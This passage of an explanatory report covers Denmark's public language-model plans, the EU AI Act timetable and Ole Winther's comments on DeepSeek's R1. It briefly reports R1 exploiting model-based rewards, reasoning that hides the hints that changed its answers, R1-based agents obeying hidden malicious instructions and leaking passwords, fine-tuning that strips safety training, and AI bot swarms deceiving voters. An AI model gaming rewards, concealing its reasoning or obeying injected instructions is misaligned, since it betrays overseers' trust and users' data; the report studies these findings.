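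They proposed a committee of people with much to gain or lose from the technology, including dyslexics, engineers, elderly people, care assistants and schoolteachers, to check whether Danish law and the coming EU rules left anyone behind. They also proposed asking foundations, private donors and politicians for money to run the model. They wrote that Denmark should not act alone but could go first, as British campaigners against nuclear weapons had in 1958.

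The comparison with Cern works for sharing the costs of a public language model, but less well for the model itself. Cern can take twenty years over an experiment because no company sells what its accelerators produce, while a public language model would compete with companies that replace their products several times a year.

### The EU timetable

In June 2023 the group expected the EU to adopt the AI Act within a year and then allow 24 months for preparation, so they concluded that no rules would apply before late 2025 or early 2026. They were right about adoption. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, but its duties take effect in stages.

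| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| General application of the Act | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| High-risk systems that stand alone | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

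The first bans therefore came earlier than the group thought possible, and most of the rest came later. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the two high-risk dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out. According to ComplexDiscovery, the law did not change the general date of August 2026 or the full enforcement powers that the EU's AI Office gets with it.

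For the clerk, the timetable depends on the task. The stand-alone category covers access to essential services, so a system that helps decide who receives a public benefit does not have to meet the strict requirements until December 2027, four and a half years after the article. A model that only edits her letters would normally fall outside the category. The group's fear that regulation would be "too late" was therefore justified for the decisions that matter most to citizens.

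### What Denmark and Europe paid for

Denmark did fund public language models, but with the aim of solving well-defined tasks "rather than competing directly" with Google and OpenAI, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Ministry of Digital Affairs grants a total of 30.7 Million to ambitious*. The state gave DKK 30.7 million (about €4 million), including DKK 20.7 million for 2024 to 2027, to Danish Foundation Models. The project is run by the universities of Copenhagen, Aarhus and Southern Denmark and the Alexandra Institute, a research and technology organisation. The models are free to use, including for businesses, and the researchers document how they train them.

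The project had released its first models by June 2026. Peter Schneider-Kamp, who leads the University of Southern Denmark's part of the work, says in the university's *Danish language model project enters a new phase with stronger national computing* that researchers had sometimes waited up to five days for a graphics chip to train on. A national supercomputer called BITTEN, which opened in Sønderborg that May, should shorten the wait. In August the university and the company Ordbogen presented Mimir. *Denmark takes the lead in the race for small language models* (Lundgreen, 2026) describes it as part of a race for small models, which a country of six million can enter, though the group had a different race in mind.

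The body most similar to the proposed committee is CAISA, the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society, which advises public authorities and businesses but is run by researchers rather than care assistants and schoolteachers. According to DTU Compute, it has DKK 20 million for its first three years. Adler-Nissen is its director, as University Post's *New AI centre launches at University of Copenhagen* reports, and Lehmann is one of its ten chief researchers. In March 2025 ten of the centre's researchers argued in Politiken that Denmark could show the way in AI. SODAS (2025), the University of Copenhagen's centre for social data science, lists Adler-Nissen, Lehmann and Søgaard among them, but not Winther.

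The European Commission wants to build AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for AI, and has earmarked around €20 billion to get them started, almost 5,000 times the Danish project's grant. But computers are only one part of a public alternative, and a gigafactory could just as well serve private companies. According to the University of Copenhagen (2026), CAISA's researchers complain that nobody has said clearly what the centres are for or who may use them.

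### Should the public sector build its own model?

The case against starts with cost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, over twenty times the whole Danish grant. The group's reply was that operation costs more than training, but this depends on the number of users. If N people each ask q questions a day and an answer costs c, a year of operation costs

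365 × N × q × c

If an answer costs a tenth of a euro cent and each person asks five questions a day, serving a hundred million Europeans would cost about €183 million a year, which would soon exceed the price of training. Serving a million Danes would cost less than €2 million a year. So the group's claim is plausible for a European model but wrong for a Danish one trained from scratch. Either model would need regular retraining to keep up.

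Speed and quality are harder problems. Researchers who wait days for a chip cannot match companies that own tens of thousands of them. Recruitment has probably become harder too, since P1's media list includes an August 2025 headline about an "extreme wage war" in Silicon Valley. If the public model is clearly worse, the clerk has the same reason as before to use the commercial one.

Supporters can answer that she doesn't need the best model, only one that is lawful and good enough. A public body can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, so that citizens' data stay there. The group allowed for this by leaving open whether a public model had to be trained from scratch. The remaining objection is that the public body would depend on companies that could stop publishing such models. Schneider-Kamp argues that Denmark cannot rely on American or Chinese companies forever,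 and that even the largest international models often do poorly on tests of Danish culture. His project benefits from that argument, but the risk is real. Schneier, in *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, objects on similar grounds to leaving the technology to a few American companies.

The strongest form of the group's idea is therefore a public service that runs open models and adapts them to Danish, with enough expertise to train its own if new open models stop being released. Building a European rival to OpenAI from scratch is much harder to justify while good models are free to download. *Sprogmodeller i Danmark*, a report on the public sector's options by KL, the association of Danish municipalities, treats a Danish model as one of several possible routes.

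### Work and schools

The June article was fairly hopeful about work. The group expected language models to raise productivity, ease labour shortages and help people with disabilities, but also warned of greater inequality and less freedom. The explicit warning about job losses is in the May article that Winther did not sign, so it is not evidence that he had given up the optimistic view he held in 2018.

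Researchers in Copenhagen compared more than three million freelance jobs posted online before and after ChatGPT's release. Demand fell for translation, copywriting and simple programming and rose for some other skills, the University of Copenhagen (2025) reports. Freelancers are the easiest workers to stop hiring, so the effect may appear among them sooner than among employees. The data also come from a time when models were much weaker than those of 2026.

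The group argued that until the EU's rules applied, people's main protection besides existing law would be their own critical sense, so teaching them about AI was crucial. Winther had been more specific in April. He wanted screens removed from Danish primary and lower secondary schools, because pupils lose their concentration to social media, and he wanted AI tools to give each pupil individual help around the clock. These are compatible if pupils use the AI tools at home, but pupils with better equipment and support there would then benefit more, which is the kind of inequality the June article warned about. He does not seem to have returned in public to schools, jobs or regulation since 2023.

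## His comments on DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. About a week later Winther welcomed it in a short interview with his department at DTU. He was right that outsiders could now study and adapt a model close to the best commercial ones. But R1 was less open than he suggested, and its visible reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reaches an answer. He also warned that language models could run huge numbers of fake profiles, and later research has made this danger more credible.

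### What he told DTU

Winther told DTU Compute that R1 was similar to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, except that DeepSeek had published its training recipe and the trained models. He said researchers had often struggled to reproduce others' work, and that R1 felt to them like "a kind of liberation moment" because "monopoly companies" had constantly told them that nobody else could develop such complicated models. He concluded that Europe could take part as well.

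Winther said that anyone could fine-tune R1 for new purposes. He said the Danish search and chat startup he was involved in could build Danish applications on it, and the state could in principle use it for the Danish language model mentioned in the government's digitalisation strategy. He did not name the startup, but the description fits Raffle, and a good free model could lower such a company's costs and make it less dependent on OpenAI. He disclosed his involvement, though, and readers can check most of what he said against DeepSeek's papers.

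In January 2025 Winther described R1 as a model that "thinks aloud", finds that something was wrong and tries another way. In April 2023 he had warned that language models could not determine whether their answers were true. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between R1 and those earlier models.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3, a model it had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it is much cheaper to train and run than its size suggests.

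*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose answers a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests. Another reward covers the format, but nothing scores the reasoning itself.

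The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training compares each answer's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the scores A_i, called advantages, are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. This is the AlphaGo rule from Winther's 2016 lecture, with the advantage replacing the +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and with two added terms that keep the changes small.

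The comparison makes a rare success count for more. If only one of 16 answers is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The problems therefore have to be ones the model solves only some of the time.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, and fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. More reinforcement learning followed.

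| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces (share of human competitors beaten) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

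All figures are percentages from Guo and colleagues. The V3 column shows the finished chat model, which DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning from an R1-type model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The base model's 15.6% is therefore a better starting point for comparison.

The gains were largest where a program could check the answer. R1 still got seven in ten of the short factual questions wrong, so Winther's 2023 warning continued to apply to plain facts. Guo and colleagues also found that rewards from another language model, which they used for general helpfulness, were easy to exploit. When they trained R1 on these rewards for too long, the reward kept rising while R1 got worse at programming.

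### The "aha moment"

Winther highlighted what DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". A version of R1-Zero was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After squaring both sides twice, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the first step. R1-Zero almost never used the word "wait" in its reasoning early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it often after step 8,000.

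No one had rewarded the model for using the word. Training probably made such checks more common because the model reached the right answer more often when it checked its work. But training probably did not create the habit from nothing. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and co-authors found similar self-corrections in the V3 base model before any reinforcement learning. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematical reasoning from the web, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

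Winther said that users could follow how the model "reasons its way to something". R1's users could read far more of the reasoning than o1's users, who saw only a summary at the time. But the text may not reveal what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. R1's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 39% of those cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 25%.

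Iván Arcuschin and co-authors (2025) used questions without planted hints and got a milder result. They asked models whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X, and looked for cases where a model argued for the same answer to both. R1 did this systematically in only 0.37% of question pairs. But this test detects only reasoning that contradicts itself, so it would miss an explanation that was consistent but misleading.

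R1's conversational tone is also partly a product decision. DeepSeek had people, and then a language model, rewrite R1-Zero's reasoning in the first person because users find that more engaging. The company then fine-tuned R1 on the rewritten reasoning. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may win "unwarranted trust".

### Open source or open-weight?

Winther called R1 open source. DeepSeek released the parameters under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to change and sell the model, and described the training method in detail. It did not release the training data or the full training code. The Open Source Initiative's October 2024 definition of open-source AI requires the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a comparable system. R1 is an open-weight model by that standard, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark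 Paper* also calls it one.

The missing data and code hardly matter to a company like Raffle, because the parameters are enough for fine-tuning. They matter more to researchers trying to reproduce other people's results, whose frustration Winther described. Within days of the release, the AI platform Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild them.

### Two thousand chips

Winther said DeepSeek had used only 2,000 graphics chips to train V3, while GPT-4 had needed nearly ten times as many. The first figure is right. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and 2.788 million chip hours, which would cost $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI gets almost the same total for pre-training by multiplying the reported 180,000 chip hours per trillion tokens by the 14.8 trillion tokens used. The reinforcement learning and extra fine-tuning for R1 added about $294,000.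 These sums cover the final training but not the earlier research and trial runs for V3, so they are lower than the full cost of developing the model.

The second figure is harder to support because OpenAI has never published its chip count. Winther gave no source, but he may have had an industry estimate in mind. In 2023 Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. That chip count is twelve times DeepSeek's, so "nearly 10 times" is about right if their estimate is accurate.

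Counting chips is a crude comparison, however, since an A100 is much slower than an H800. A common rule puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that makes

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

against Patel and Wong's estimate of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a ratio of between six and seven. GPT-4 was also two years older, and methods had improved in the meantime. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a fairer comparison because it came out in the same year as V3 and Meta published the figures. It took 30.84 million hours on faster chips, eleven times as many as V3, and did no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). DeepSeek's efficiency was therefore real, even if the GPT-4 comparison is shaky.

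Winther said R1 had challenged the belief that AI needed a large expansion of data centres, and that Nvidia's fall on the stock market was no surprise. Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or $589 billion, on 27 January 2025, the largest one-day loss in history, according to the technology writer Mitch Leslie. Investors soon changed their minds, and the company's value later passed $5 trillion. Its data-centre revenue rose from $35.6 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 to $51.2 billion in the quarter ending in October.

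Cheaper training need not reduce the demand for chips. If each answer needs a tenth of the computing and people ask for twenty times as many, total computing doubles. Reasoning models also increase demand because they may write thousands of words before a short answer. DeepSeek wanted more chips. Its chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that the American ban on exporting advanced chips was. Winther's remark made the challenge look stronger than it was, though he did not predict that demand would fall.

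### Running R1 in Denmark

Winther pointed out that DeepSeek's own app sends data to China, but said this would not happen if Danes set up the model themselves. This is correct in that the downloaded model is a file of numbers and cannot send anything by itself. With one byte per parameter, the file takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight high-end chips with 80 gigabytes each. Many users therefore choose one of six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Chinese and American open models on R1's output.

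The risk returns when a company connects the model to email or internal files. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested how AI agents responded to malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. Agents built on an updated R1 were on average twelve times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on leading American models, and some sent out users' passwords in simulations. The centre has an interest in comparisons that favour American companies, but the weakness does not depend on where the model runs.

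Running R1 locally does not remove its censorship either, because DeepSeek trained much of it into the parameters. Winther's example was the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, which R1 would not discuss. He said users could "change the code" to make it answer, though strictly they would change the parameters. The American search company Perplexity did this in February 2025, when it released R1 1776, a version it had fine-tuned on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics. Perplexity reported that the model's reasoning was as good as before.

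Removing refusals may not remove every political effect. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the downloadable R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive words, and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. A Danish company that tested only for refusals would miss this kind of fault.

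Winther also found R1 good at Danish, and said it translated a question into English, worked out the answer and replied in Danish. Guo and colleagues list the English reasoning as a limitation. They optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and it may even answer in English when the question is in another language. They reported no results for Danish.

### Can Europe take part?

The best evidence for Winther's conclusion came five months later, in June 2025, when the French company Mistral released Magistral, a reasoning model it had trained with a variant of DeepSeek's published group method. The larger of Magistral's two versions scored 73.6% on the 2024 AIME, close to R1's score and up from 26.8% before the reinforcement learning.

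Keeping up with closed models is harder. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. R1 was 130 days behind at its release, counting from the day OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

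The size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The analysis also found that the gap was smallest around R1's release, so Winther may have been speaking at an unusually good moment for open models.

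Danish companies that want to build on an open model can easily accept a lag of a few months. Training a leading model is much harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), while the Danish model that Lundgreen describes has one billion. DeepSeek was not a small outsider either, since a Chinese hedge fund funded it. R1 disproved the claim that only the American giants could train a leading model, but it did not show that a European university group could. Winther does not seem to have commented publicly on Kimi or any other later model.

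### A hundred thousand fake profiles

At the end of the interview, Winther warned that language models would soon be good enough to act as "robots unleashed on social media" and could interfere in elections. Someone could set up 100,000 fake profiles and instruct a model to promote certain opinions through them while sounding reasonable and well argued. If people could not tell that a bot was writing, this fake crowd might manipulate them. He wanted social media companies to develop ways to detect and exclude fake profiles, and said society must demand it.

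If each profile in such a campaign posts five times a day and each post takes 1,000 tokens, including the reasoning, the campaign needs 500 million tokens a day. At DeepSeek's release price of $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, the text would cost about $1,100 a day. Setting up the accounts would cost more. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in December 2025, tracks what sellers charge for the phone verification that platforms require. The average price was $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, so 100,000 verifications would cost about $10,000 in Britain and almost $500,000 in Japan.

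People have trouble recognising the bots. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time and then say which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, participants chose it 73% of the time. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum and reported in a draft that these changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments. The figure has had little scrutiny because the researchers dropped plans to publish after users and moderators protested, and it comes from a forum where people ask to be persuaded.

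There is less evidence of a real campaign on the scale Winther described. OpenAI's reports on covert campaigns that used its models in 2024 and 2025 mostly describe small audiences, but OpenAI can see only its own users. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no supplier who could notice the campaign and close the account. Fine-tuning that removes Chinese censorship can also remove safety training, a risk Guo and colleagues acknowledge for R1. Winther praised the freedom to alter the model and warned about bot farms in the same interview, but he did not discuss the connection.

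Daniel Thilo Schroeder and co-authors (2026), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, describe nearly the same scenario. They add that the profiles could keep a consistent identity for months, coordinate with one another and adjust to how people respond, which would defeat filters that look for copied text. Like Winther, they want platforms to search continuously for coordinated accounts, and also propose an independent network of observers to share evidence. They argue about what is becoming possible and do not measure what has happened.

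Detection can also exclude real people, a drawback Winther did not mention. Suppose a platform has four million real Danish users and 100,000 fake ones, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the real users. It would flag 95,000 fake users and 40,000 real ones, so about three in ten of the users it excluded would be real. Identity checks would reduce such errors, but they would also end anonymity for people who have good reasons to want it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risk of manipulation through fake or automated accounts. Like Winther, it leaves much of the choice of method to the companies.
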